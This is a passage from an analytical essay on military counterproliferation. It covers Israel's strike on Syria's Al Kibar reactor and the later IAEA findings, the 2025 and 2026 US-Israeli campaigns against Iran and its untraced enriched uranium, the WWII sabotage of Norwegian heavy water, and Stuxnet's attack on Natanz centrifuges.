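Syria's reactor at Al Kibar, in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor, was of the kind that France had refused to sell to Iraq. It used gas for cooling and graphite to slow the neutrons. American and Israeli officials believed that North Korea had helped to build it, and NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit, says it was modeled on North Korea's 25-megawatt (thermal) research reactor at Yongbyon. As a rule of thumb, such a reactor makes a little under one gram of plutonium for each megawatt of heat it produces over a day. A copy running 300 days a year would have made about 7 kilograms annually, nearly one significant quantity.

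That is close to what Israel had feared from Osirak, but unlike that reactor, Al Kibar had no French staff, and the IAEA did not visit because Syria had not declared the site.

Syria worked hard to hide the project. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026) collects the published accounts, some of which rest on anonymous intelligence sources. General Mohammed Suleiman, the presidential adviser who oversaw the work, assumed that Israel could intercept electronic messages, so he had motorcycle couriers carry paper plans in wax-sealed envelopes. Staff learned only what their own tasks required. Amos Yadlin, who headed Israeli military intelligence at the time, says that in 2006 Israel knew perhaps 5 or 6 percent of what there was to know.

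The breakthrough came in early March 2007, when Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, was in Vienna for a meeting of the IAEA's board. According to the journalist David Makovsky, Mossad agents entered the home where Othman was staying and copied the contents of his computer in less than an hour. They found photographs from inside the building at Al Kibar, which looked very much like the reactor at Yongbyon. Another account describes a similar operation against a different official in a London hotel that July, and both accounts may be true.

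Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President George W. Bush to destroy the reactor. Bush accepted the evidence but preferred to expose the project and apply diplomatic pressure. Israeli intelligence estimated that the reactor would start up in about two months, and Olmert decided to act alone. Israeli aircraft bombed the building on the night of September 5, 2007.

Israel had announced the Osirak raid within a day, but it did not officially acknowledge the 2007 strike on Syria until March 2018. Syria protested about the violation of its airspace but otherwise said little. The United States did not publish its evidence until April 2008.

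Syria did not retaliate, probably in part because President Bashar al-Assad could hardly avenge a reactor he denied having, and because Israel did not publicly humiliate him by boasting about the strike. Nobody outside his circle knows his reasoning, though, and he may simply have feared losing a war.

Silence also gave Syria time to clear the site. Zappei and Colborne report in *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026) that Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, has said the Syrians very possibly set off explosions there themselves to obstruct an investigation. Inspectors took samples in 2008 and found uranium particles, which Syria blamed on Israeli munitions. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building had "very likely" been a reactor. Its board declared Syria in breach of its obligations and reported it to the UN Security Council, but Assad's government never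 gave a full account.

### What inspectors found in 2026

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government agreed to cooperate. IAEA inspectors had taken samples in 2024 at three sites linked to the reactor. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reports that the samples contained uranium from human activity. But the inspectors still didn't know where the reactor's fuel was, or whether there was any.

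Syria told them about another site in a letter of July 17, 2026. The letter followed a dispute, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), over a place that officials called "Site 99", which is almost certainly the same site. Israel had bombed its entrances shortly after Assad fell, and Israeli officials said they had threatened to bomb it again. When American officials raised the matter, members of the new Syrian government said they hadn't known there was nuclear material there.

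Inspectors who went in during August had to tear down walls and squeeze through narrow passages to reach the material, Grossi said in the Associated Press's *Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons* (2026). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, of which about 55 tonnes was in finished fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste. A reactor like Yongbyon's holds about 50 tonnes, so Syria had enough finished rods for roughly one full load.

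*IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy 2026) describes the IAEA's report of September 1, which confirmed that Al Kibar was a reactor under construction and that Syria had made the fuel at its own plant. By then, excavation had uncovered the cooling system. According to the Associated Press, the report also linked one of the other sites to "planned reprocessing activities". There is no public evidence that Syria ever ran a reprocessing plant.

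Grossi called the reactor "almost completed" and very efficient at making material for weapons, but said the former government's intentions "cannot be judged". On September 9 the IAEA's board ended its finding of non-compliance, as Murphy reports in *IAEA board draws a line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (2026). The fuel is now under IAEA surveillance, and Syria intends to keep it.

The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, says that the new findings are unsurprising and do not show the full scope of the project or of North Korea's part in it.

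The findings make the raid look more consequential than it did in 2011, when Kreps and Fuhrmann counted it as a modest success. Syria had a nearly finished reactor and enough fuel to load it, so the slowest part of the work was almost over. It would still have had to run the reactor, build or finish a reprocessing plant and design a bomb.

They also show that an attacker can stop a weapons program without finding all of it, if it destroys the chokepoint, which in Syria was the reactor. The fuel stayed undeclared for almost 19 years after the raid, and Syria made no weapon from it. Natural uranium is useless for making a bomb without a reactor or an enrichment plant. Yadlin says the Israelis concentrated on the main building because they expected any uranium in Syria to lose its value once the reactor was gone.

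The leftover fuel would have saved a future Syrian program, or whoever captured the site, the work of refining the metal and making the rods. That is why Israel was still watching the site and bombing its entrances so long after the raid had succeeded.

### Why Iraq continued and Syria stopped

Neither Iraq nor Syria replaced the reactor it lost. Iraq continued its weapons program by switching to enrichment, and Syria has no known second route to a weapon.

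The stage of the program doesn't explain this very well. Braut-Hegghammer hypothesizes that states with little nuclear infrastructure are the most likely to give up after an attack. But Syria, with a fuel plant and plans for reprocessing, was in some ways further along in 2007 than Iraq had been in 1981. Who had the skills probably mattered more. A former director at Syria's Scientific Studies and Research Centre said that North Korea provided the most important part of the expertise and design, while Syria supplied the site, security and infrastructure. American officials said in 2008 that North Korean help had continued after the raid, so Syria may not have lost its supplier entirely. But it would have had to ask North Korea for a second reactor while foreign intelligence agencies were watching for one.

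Iraq had depended on France just as heavily for Osirak, but it had its own physicists and the money to hire thousands more people and buy equipment abroad. When France declined to rebuild the reactor, the physicists worked on methods that didn't need one.

Publicity may have mattered too. Israel's open attack left Saddam with a public defeat to respond to, and it also gave him cover, since much of the world assumed that it had destroyed his nuclear program. Assad faced less pressure at home to respond. After the United States published its evidence in 2008, inspectors were also asking him about a project that he had hidden from them from the start. That August, Israeli commandos killed Suleiman, who had managed the project.

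From 2011 the civil war gave Assad more urgent uses for his money, and he lost control of much of the east, including the area around Al Kibar. But the war doesn't explain why he apparently didn't start again in the three and a half years before it, when he could have. Saddam, by comparison, had Jafar back at work within three months of the 1981 strike.

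## Bombing a dispersed program: Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iraq and Syria each depended on one reactor, which Israel destroyed in one raid. In 2025, Iran was enriching uranium at several plants, one of them deep inside a mountain, and making its own centrifuges. Its stock of highly enriched uranium was small enough to move by truck. Israel and the United States bombed this program in a twelve-day campaign in June 2025. Eight months later they began a much larger war against Iran, partly for the same purpose.

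### What Iran had by June 2025

Outsiders knew of three working enrichment plants, two at Natanz and one at Fordow, where the centrifuges sat under tens of meters of rock. A complex at Isfahan converted uranium from one chemical form to another and had tunnels for storage. On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, also at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but Israel started bombing that day and they never went, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, a Reuters report of November 2026 carried by CNA.

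Iran could also replace the centrifuges it lost. It had been making them for years, and the IAEA had been unable to keep count of them since 2021, when Iran stopped letting it monitor the workshops. Grossi told reporters in April 2026 that Iran had made "exponential progress" since the 2015 nuclear deal, when it had a much smaller program and one type of centrifuge (Associated Press, in the Korea Herald).

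The stock of enriched uranium turned out to matter more than the buildings. Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent, containing roughly 265 kilograms of uranium-235. That is about ten and a half of the IAEA's significant quantities, which fits Grossi's statement that the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs.

At 60 percent enrichment, fewer than 5 of the 993 uranium-238 atoms in the earlier count are left. Engineers use separative work as a better measure of effort than the number of atoms removed. By that measure, going from 60 percent to weapons grade takes only about 1 percent of the work needed to reach weapons grade from natural uranium. A few hundred modern centrifuges could complete this last step for one bomb within weeks.

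Iran's large plants existed to do the other 99 percent of the work. By June 2025 they had done it for about ten bombs' worth of material, so destroying the plants could not undo that work unless Iran also lost the material.

### The twelve-day campaign

Israel attacked on June 13, hitting Natanz, Isfahan, air defenses and missile sites, and killing military commanders and nuclear scientists. It had no bomb that could reach the centrifuges at Fordow, but the United States did. On June 22, American B-2 bombers hit Fordow and Natanz with fourteen 30,000-pound bombs built to burrow into rock before exploding, and a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. A ceasefire followed two days later.

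Iran's government counted somewhat more than 1,000 dead. Iranian missiles killed about 30 people in Israel.

President Donald Trump immediately said that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. Within days, officials and agencies gave very different estimates of how long the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program. The last row of the table comes from *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*, a May 2026 Reuters report published in The Straits Times and based on three anonymous sources.

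| Who made the estimate | What it was | What it rested on |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency, within days | A delay of a few months | An early damage assessment, which the agency held with low confidence |
| John Ratcliffe, CIA director, within days | Key facilities destroyed, with years needed to rebuild them | New intelligence from a source or method that he called historically reliable but did not identify |
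| Grossi, within a week | Iran could be enriching again in months | The IAEA's knowledge of Iran's industry and skills, without a visit |
| Pentagon, early July 2025 | A delay of one to two years | Internal intelligence assessments |
| US intelligence agencies, later | Nine months to a year to build a weapon, up from three to six months | A broad consensus among several agencies |

Ratcliffe and Grossi were partly answering different questions. Ratcliffe was talking about rebuilding the facilities, and Grossi about getting some centrifuges running. Both could easily be right, since a state that already has uranium at 60 percent doesn't need another plant like Natanz to enrich it to weapons grade. It does need to turn the uranium into metal, and the attacks hit the facilities at Isfahan that could have done that, which may explain some of the added months.

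The later American estimate is the most useful because it covers the whole path to a weapon. Comparing the two ranges gives an added delay of three to nine months. For comparison, a decade after the strike on Osirak, Iraq was still two to four years from having enough material for a bomb.

The estimate measures how long Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to, and it isn't clear that Iran had decided. Iran denies wanting one. US intelligence agencies and the IAEA say that it halted its warhead work in 2003, although Israel and some experts think it secretly kept important parts of that effort. If nobody was building a weapon in June 2025, there was no completion date to push back. Reiter raises this objection to counting strikes on dormant programs as successes. In that case, the campaign lengthened only the time Iran would need if it later decided to build a bomb. That still has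 some value to an attacker, provided the attacker can tell when Iran starts building.

### The war of 2026

In late February 2026 the IAEA reported that Iran had not let it into any of the four declared enrichment plants since the strikes. According to NDTV Profit, the agency could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching. American and Iranian negotiators were meeting in Geneva that week, and on February 28 the United States and Israel attacked Iran.

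Vice President JD Vance wrote on March 2 that the goal of the operation was to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Was It Worth It?*, a highly critical assessment from June 2026, the historian Max Boot lists broader aims: regime change, the destruction of the nuclear and missile programs, and an end to Iran's support for armed groups such as Hezbollah. The targets fit Boot's list better than Vance's statement. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and by April 6 American forces had hit more than 13,000 targets, most of them unrelated to uranium.

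Israel did most of the bombing of nuclear sites, including a uranium-processing plant in late March. Isfahan was attacked again, though less heavily than in 2025. Grossi said the enrichment plant Iran had declared there the previous June had apparently not been damaged in either year.

Iran had also learned from the first campaign. The Spokesman-Review's *Iran has limited the impact of US strikes, intelligence says* summarizes Western military assessments from April 2026, which credit Iranian planning with limiting the damage. Iran had scattered its missile launchers, kept moving them between sites, chosen successors for senior commanders and given provincial commanders more power to act alone. These measures protected the armed forces rather than the nuclear program, but they made it harder to quickly finish a war meant to settle the nuclear question.

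The two sides agreed to a truce on April 7. By then Iran had choked off the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil, and the United States then blockaded Iranian ports. In mid-June Trump and the Iranians signed a memorandum that formally ended the war. Boot says it promised Iran relief from sanctions, access to frozen money and a $300 billion reconstruction fund, while Iran pledged free passage through the strait for sixty days. The memorandum left limits on the nuclear program to later talks.

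It did not hold, and the Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) attributes the collapse to the dispute over the strait. In July, Iran attacked American bases across the region and killed three Americans in Jordan. After more weeks of fighting, American strikes in late August and early September killed Iranian soldiers and civilians, according to Ynet's *US intelligence* (2026). American aircraft hit a missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island as recently as November 17, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026).

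In early December Qatar was still trying to restart talks. UN Secretary-General António Guterres suggested that Iran might keep a limited right to enrich uranium in return for reopening the strait, but Trump said he was no longer seeking a deal, according to Albeu's *Guterres calls US attack on Iran a mistake*.

### Deaths and costs

Iran's health ministry counted at least 3,468 Iranian dead. Estimates of how many were civilians vary. In the worst documented case, an apparently American missile destroyed a school on the first day. Iranian officials say at least 175 people died there. Boot, who describes it as a girls' school, gives 170.

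*The costs of the Iran war* (2026), a New York Times article published in The Straits Times just after the memorandum, gives other countries' losses. Iranian attacks had killed 26 people in Israel, and the American military had lost 13 members. Israel had renewed its attacks on Lebanon as part of the wider war, and Lebanon's health ministry put the dead there at about 3,700. If that is right, more people died in Lebanon than in Iran, though Boot, writing the same day, says only that at least 2,000 had died in Lebanon.

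The two ministries' counts plus the Israeli and American losses come to a little over 7,200 deaths, excluding people killed in the Gulf states and at sea and most of those killed since June. Iran lost about one in 26,000 of its people. By that measure the war was far from mass killing, but it killed several times as many people as the 2025 campaign and, by the American estimate, did not delay Iran's nuclear program any further.

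A Pentagon official told Congress in May that the war had cost the American military about $29 billion, excluding repairs to its bases. Moody's Analytics put the total cost to American taxpayers and consumers at $132 billion or more, mostly because of fuel prices. Boot adds that the United States fired over 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles and used more than half of its Patriot air-defense missiles, which could take up to six years to replace. He also cites estimates of $58 billion in damage to the Gulf states and $300 billion to rebuild Iran.

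Not all of this can fairly be attributed to counterproliferation, since the war had other aims and most of the bombs hit other targets. But a government that wants to bomb a defended country's nuclear sites repeatedly has to deal with that country's air defenses and missiles, and it can't control how the country retaliates. Iran retaliated most effectively by closing a shipping lane, which it could have done without a nuclear program.

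### Why the American estimate did not change

In May 2026, after the truce, Reuters's sources said that American agencies still thought Iran would need up to a year to build a weapon. That estimate had not changed since the previous summer, despite more than two months of war and truce.

This was partly because the United States had concentrated on Iran's leadership and conventional forces. Some analysts also thought that few of the remaining large nuclear targets would be easy and safe to destroy. Eric Brewer, a former American intelligence analyst now at NTI, said that as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material, probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach.

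White House spokeswoman Olivia Wales gave a different account, saying that the 2025 operation had obliterated Iran's nuclear facilities and that the 2026 war built on that by "decimating" the defense industry that Iran had used as a shield for its nuclear ambitions. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and other officials argued that Iran would now be less able to defend its sites if it rushed to build a bomb.

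Most of the White House account is compatible with the intelligence. The attacks wrecked the three known working plants, and weaker air defenses make the next raid easier. But neither fact changes what Iran still has, most importantly uranium enriched to 60 percent. The White House is wrong to judge the program by the state of its buildings.

The agencies could also be wrong. Some assessments differ from the consensus, and Reuters notes that Iran may have lost more time than the estimates suggest, partly because Israel has killed so many of its leading nuclear scientists. The estimate comes from unnamed sources describing documents that nobody outside the government has seen. It is still the best public evidence of the delay, and those sources had little reason to make Iran look stronger than it was.

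Lengthening the timeline substantially would probably require removing or destroying the uranium. American officials considered sending ground troops into the tunnels at Isfahan to take it, which Reuters called dangerous. In October Trump said again that he was not considering ground troops. The other option is an agreement, and Grossi has talked with Russia and others about sending the material abroad or blending it down to a lower enrichment.

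The 73 tonnes of uranium that survived the raid in Syria were almost useless for a weapon without a reactor. Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium weighs less than a hundredth as much, but it needs only a small centrifuge hall to reach weapons grade. The later an attacker strikes, the more of a program's work has already gone into material that is easy to move.

### The uranium that inspectors can't trace

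Before June 2025, the IAEA inspected sites in Iran almost daily. On June 9, a satellite photographed a truck carrying 18 blue containers into a tunnel at Isfahan. Inspectors last verified Iran's stock of 60 percent enriched uranium the next day, three days before the bombing. The IAEA believes the containers held highly enriched uranium and that about 200 kilograms of the stock is in the Isfahan tunnels. Grossi thinks it has probably been there ever since, but he calls this a "best estimate" because nobody has been able to check whether the agency's seals are still in place.

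The rest of the 60 percent stock is harder to locate. Some nuclear material was at Natanz and Fordow and may be under rubble, or Iran may have moved it. The IAEA has also lost track of 8,599.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to lower levels, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«الطاقة الذرية» قلقة من منشأة تخصيب مجهولة الموقع في أصفهان*, an Arabic account of the confidential report the agency sent to its members on November 13, 2026.

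That report says the IAEA doesn't know the exact location or condition of the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran didn't declare until 2025, or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats think the plant is in the tunnel network, which would put it next to about 200 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, but a senior diplomat told Reuters that its location and condition remain unknown. The agency also says it can't rule out that Iran has diverted declared material from peaceful use.

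Iran has made an exception for the nuclear power station at Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to about 4.5 percent. Inspectors went there in June, as reported in JNS's *IAEA ‘can’t provide any information’ on Tehran’s enriched uranium*, and again in September. Inspectors can learn very little from those visits about any work on a weapon.

The loss of inspections changes how much the added months help. Let T be the time Iran needs once it starts building a bomb, and d the time before outsiders notice. Outsiders then have T − d to respond. Before the strikes, inspectors were supposed to check the enriched uranium every month, so we can assume d was about one month. With T at three to six months, that left two to five months to respond.

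The strikes raised T to between nine and twelve months, but nobody outside Iran can be sure what d is now. If d is seven months, outsiders would have two to five months to respond, the same as before. If noticing would take longer than seven months, the bombing has left them less time to respond, even though it lengthened Iran's path to a weapon.

This is a simplification, because Israeli and American intelligence services have been very good at penetrating Iran and might notice within weeks. But a spy's report may be wrong, and other governments have to take it on trust, whereas an IAEA inspector can count sealed containers and publish the result. Intelligence services can also miss an entire enrichment effort, as they did in Iraq before 1991.

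### Who ended the inspections

On November 19, 2026, the United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a meeting of the IAEA's board, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that the accusation reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim, as Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

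Najafi has a point about the cause. Inspectors were working in Iran until two countries bombed sites they had been visiting. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty still obliges Iran to accept safeguards, and Iran has now refused access to the bombed sites for about seventeen months, including long periods when no one was bombing it.

Iran says that inspectors can't return until the war ends permanently and the United States meets Iran's other conditions. Deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi repeated this in mid-November, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. Some of this is bargaining, but Iran also has a practical reason to keep quiet, since honestly declaring where its uranium is would give attackers a list of targets.

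Some Iranian lawmakers want to leave the NPT, and in September they submitted a bill to do so (Press TV, *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026). Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the parliament's national security commission, said on November 23 that parliament would pass such a law quickly once the state decided to withdraw (TASS, *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*).

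So far Iran has only threatened to withdraw, and its leaders may find the threat more useful than withdrawal itself. Withdrawal would have less practical effect now than in early 2025, because inspectors already can't see the material that matters. But it would remove the legal obligation that other governments are using to press for the inspectors' return.

### Whether Iran is rebuilding

Grossi said in October 2026 that he had seen no indication that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the nuclear facilities damaged in either year. Boot writes that Iran probably hasn't enriched any uranium since June 2025. If they are right, the bombing has been more effective than the American estimate suggests. About a year and a half has passed since the first campaign, longer than the agencies think Iran would need to build a bomb, and there is no public evidence that it has one.

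One explanation is that Iran's leaders fear another attack and have decided not to rebuild. They may also be unable to, because scientists are dead, the economy is in very bad shape and foreign aircraft are overhead. More worryingly, Iran may have started again somewhere else. Satellites are good at spotting repairs to a known building but may miss work at a new site, and Iraq rebuilt elsewhere after the 1981 strike.

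The obvious candidate is Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified underground site near Natanz that the United States did not bomb in its earlier strikes. Nobody has publicly verified what it is for or whether it holds nuclear material, and Iran denies any nuclear activity there. In October Trump said the United States might have to attack it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US may need to strike Iran's Pickaxe Mountain*. At the end of the month he said only "one or two sites" remained and American forces could deal with them in ten minutes, according to NDTV Profit's *'Can Do That In 10 Mins'*.

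Ten minutes may be about right for the bombing, if the bombs can reach the tunnels. The United States and Israel have shown that they can hit thousands of targets in Iran within weeks, but they have not been able to find out from the air where all the uranium is. Finding it is part of M, the cost of policing, and it is the part Soares had in mind when he doubted that an AI would bother to monitor people. More aircraft and bombs would do little to lower p for Iran until somebody knows where to aim them.

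## Sabotage: Norway's heavy water and Iran's centrifuges

Sabotage can reach machines that bombs can't, and it usually kills far fewer people than an air campaign. But it requires much better knowledge of the target, often from somebody who has worked there. During the Second World War, the Allies spent fifteen months attacking Germany's supply of heavy water in occupied Norway, and about 80 people died. More than sixty years later, the United States and Israel used software to break centrifuges in Iran, with no known deaths.

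### Why Germany needed heavy water

A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so they split more uranium-235. Ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons for this. The practical choices are very pure graphite and heavy water, in which the hydrogen atoms have an extra neutron. German physicists had largely ruled out graphite after testing samples that were probably too impure, so they depended on heavy water.

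Separating heavy water from ordinary water takes a great deal of electricity. The Norwegian company Norsk Hydro had cheap hydroelectric power at its plant in Vemork, in southern Norway. The plant was Germany's only source of heavy water, according to *Norwegian Commandos Halt Heavy Water Production*, a popular history. Germany's nuclear program depended on it partly because German scientists had mistakenly ruled out graphite as an alternative to heavy water.

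The Allies knew the plant well. Leif Tronstad, who had worked there before the war, joined the Norwegian resistance and then escaped to Britain, where he proposed a raid. The National Archives' *Audacious Raids* recounts that in July 1942 planners decided that destroying the stocks of heavy water and the equipment essential for making it was of the highest importance. The job went to the Special Operations Executive (SOE), Britain's organization for sabotage behind enemy lines.

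### The attacks on Vemork

| Operation | Date | Result | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glider landing by British engineers | November 1942 | The gliders crashed and nobody reached the plant | 41 British soldiers and airmen |
| Raid by Norwegian commandos | February 1943 | Destroyed about 500 kg of heavy water and the equipment that made it | None |
| American bombing | November 16, 1943 | Damaged the plant, after which Germany stopped production there | 21 civilians |
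| Sinking of a ferry | February 20, 1944 | Sank partly finished heavy water on its way to Germany | 4 Germans and 14 Norwegians |

Some of the 41 men survived the glider crashes, but the Gestapo executed them. The commando raid that followed succeeded and barely damaged the rest of the plant. According to Defense Media Network, the explosion was so muffled that guards mistook it for a noise the plant's equipment often made, and the whole team escaped.

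But the Germans were making heavy water again by April. Military History Online's *Sabotaging Hitler's Heavy Water* reports that SOE rejected a second raid as too difficult, so the US Army Air Forces bombed the plant instead. Only about one in seven of their bombs hit it. Hydro's own company history, *The Heroes of Telemark*, says that 140 bombers totally destroyed the power station and the electrolysis plant. Other accounts say that the heavy-water equipment survived under seven stories of reinforced concrete. Either way, the Germans expected more raids and abandoned Vemork.

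The Germans still had the partly finished heavy water and decided to ship it to Germany. The saboteurs considered blowing up the train that would carry it, but the weakest point of the route was a ferry crossing on a very deep lake. They knew Norwegian passengers would be on board. An engineer at the plant delayed the shipment so that it would cross on a Sunday, when fewer people traveled.

These attacks probably did not keep Hitler from a bomb. The German army had concluded in 1942 that nuclear weapons would not be ready in time to affect the war, and *U.S. B-17s Destroy Heavy Water Plant*, another popular history, notes that the number of German scientists working on fission was already shrinking before the ferry sank. This fits Reiter's judgement that the German scientists' errors would probably have stopped them anyway.

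The campaign may well have denied Germany a working reactor, though. In their last experiment, in early 1945, German physicists fell short of a self-sustaining reaction, and more heavy water would have helped. Even with a working reactor, they would have been a long way from a weapon. The United States had far more people and money for the work and was not being bombed, and it still took about two and a half years to get from its first reactor to a plutonium bomb.

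### How Stuxnet worked

The United States and Israel built the Stuxnet software to damage the centrifuges at Natanz, although neither government has officially acknowledged this. The journalist Kim Zetter writes in *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* (Zero Day, 2026) that the developers tested Stuxnet in the United States in early 2006. President Bush saw the results and authorized the operation.

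The control systems at Natanz had no connection to the internet, so somebody had to carry the software in. According to Zetter, a Dutch mole installed it in the fall of 2007. A later version probably arrived less directly. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) suggests that the attackers first infected the personal computers of people who worked at the plant, who then unknowingly brought Stuxnet in on a removable drive.

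The early version of Stuxnet interfered with the flow of uranium gas in some of the centrifuges, and the later one changed how fast they spun. In both cases, the operators kept seeing normal readings while the centrifuges were under strain.

This deception mattered more than the force of each attack. Iran's IR-1 centrifuge is unreliable, and officials close to the IAEA told Albright and his colleagues that as many as 10 percent could fail in a year. With 8,692 installed at the peak, up to about 870 could fail annually without any sabotage. Engineers used to replacing broken centrifuges had no obvious reason to suspect an enemy when somewhat more of them broke.

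Suppose a plant normally loses 70 centrifuges a month and an attacker breaks another 30 each month. If nobody works out why for three years, the attacker destroys 1,080. An attacker who breaks 500 in one night probably gets only those 500, because the engineers will stop everything and take the control system apart. These numbers are invented, but Stuxnet's designers seem to have reasoned similarly. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) notes that the early version targeted only a third of the machines in a section of the plant. It could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious.

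### How many centrifuges Iran lost

The usual figure, about 1,000, comes from Albright and his colleagues at the institute. They had no access to Natanz, so they worked from the IAEA's quarterly reports. The plant's centrifuges were linked in groups of 164, called cascades, and for those reports inspectors counted how many cascades were enriching uranium, how many were under vacuum (usually spinning, but with no uranium in them) and how many were out of use.

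Most of the trouble was in one section of 18 cascades, called module A26:

| Date of count | Enriching | Under vacuum | Out of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 12, 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| November 2, 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| January 31, 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| May 24, 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| August 28, 2010 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Between November and the end of January, Iran disconnected 11 cascades, which had room for 1,804 centrifuges. Albright and his colleagues estimated that Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, a little over a tenth of those installed at Natanz. They inferred that the removed centrifuges had broken.

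The inspectors' counts are good evidence that something went badly wrong, but they don't show what caused it. Bad parts could have broken the machines, but the module had worked well at first, and a manufacturing fault would not easily explain such late failures. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, admitted that enemy software had caused problems in "a limited number" of centrifuges. Settings in Stuxnet's code also closely matched the speeds of the IR-1.

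However, the institute could not confirm that Natanz had the equipment Stuxnet was written to attack, and safety systems might have protected some of the machines. Ralph Langner, a security consultant who did much of the early analysis of the code, points out in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2017) that nobody outside knows how many controllers were infected. He allows that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had another cause. Stuxnet is still the most likely explanation, but the claim that it destroyed 1,000 centrifuges rests on two inferences, that the centrifuges were removed because they had broken and that they broke because of sabotage.

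### How much time Iran lost

Iran's output of low-enriched uranium went up while the centrifuges were breaking. Albright and his colleagues found that it rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010 and then stayed steady for many months.

This is partly because most of the cascades that Iran disconnected that winter had been under vacuum and weren't producing anything. The number of cascades enriching uranium in the two older sections of the plant fell only from 24 to 23, though it had already fallen from a peak of 30 in the months before. *The Stuxnet Worm* (2010), a blog post that quotes a press report, gives the same decline in centrifuges, from 4,920 in May 2009 to 3,772 in August 2010, and says that output stayed fairly constant because Iran was making better use of the centrifuges it had.

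In mid-November 2010, Iran briefly stopped all enrichment at Natanz without giving a reason, possibly to clear Stuxnet from its computers. *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (Albright, Stricker and Walrond, 2010) said that output might have decreased that autumn. By February 2011, according to a press report reposted on the blog Recreational Nuclear Physics (2011), Iran was producing about 300 pounds (136 kilograms) of enriched uranium a month, slightly more than in the autumn. Later that year, *Iran's Nuclear Program in 2011* (Albright and Stricker) said Iran had "largely recovered".

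Estimates of the delay vary widely. Leaked internal estimates from the Obama administration put it at a year and a half to two years. It is hard to attribute a delay that long to the centrifuges that stopped enriching. If Iran had kept all 4,920 centrifuges running from May 2009 to August 2010, and the ones that stopped had performed as well as the others, it would have produced at most 30 percent more enriched uranium, equivalent to about three and a half months of production at the full rate.

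The longer estimate could be right if Stuxnet also kept Iran from expanding. By August 2010, Iran had installed nearly 3,000 more centrifuges in a third section of the plant but wasn't feeding uranium into any of them. If the unexplained failures made Iran's engineers afraid to start those machines, the sabotage delayed the program far more than the loss of the broken centrifuges did. Iran may also have had ordinary technical reasons to wait, and nobody outside the program has been able to determine why it did.

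### Whether Stuxnet was a success

Zetter describes the aim as buying time to bring Iran back to negotiations. By that standard, Stuxnet didn't need to stop enrichment, and even a few months' delay had some value. She also argues that it kept doing damage after its discovery, because Iranian engineers no longer trusted their own computers and equipment. Albright and his colleagues were more cautious. They wrote that Stuxnet failed if the goal was to destroy all the centrifuges quickly, but that it "may have succeeded, at least for a while" if the goal was to break a limited number while avoiding detection.

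The political scientist Jon Lindsay thinks that people have made far too much of Stuxnet. In *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), an exchange of letters with Lucas Kello of Oxford University, he argues that the attack only made enrichment less efficient. Kello had treated Stuxnet as evidence that digital weapons were transforming international security, and he admired its stealth. Lindsay replies that stealth also limited what the attackers could attempt, since the operation needed secrecy "to accomplish anything at all".

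Lindsay also doubts Stuxnet was cheap. The Bush administration reportedly authorized $300 million for covert projects against Iran's nuclear program, which excludes the agencies, equipment and experience the United States and Israel had already paid for. Defending against Stuxnet cost Iran much less. Once it became public, security experts around the world analyzed it and published fixes, which Iran could use for free.

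Lindsay seems right about the damage to enrichment. When Iran agreed to the 2015 nuclear deal, it had about 19,000 centrifuges installed, more than twice as many as at the 2009 peak. But his cost comparison leaves out bombing, the alternative that American and Israeli leaders had in mind. Even the full $300 million is about 1 percent of what the Pentagon said the 2026 war had cost by May. A few months' delay with no deaths could be worthwhile for the attackers even if it changed nothing in the long run.

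He has since put more weight on the wider campaign. The Hertie School's announcement of one of his talks summarizes his view that Stuxnet was one part of two decades of covert operations. An operation that delays a program by a few months is much more valuable if another one follows it.

### Corrupting the calculations

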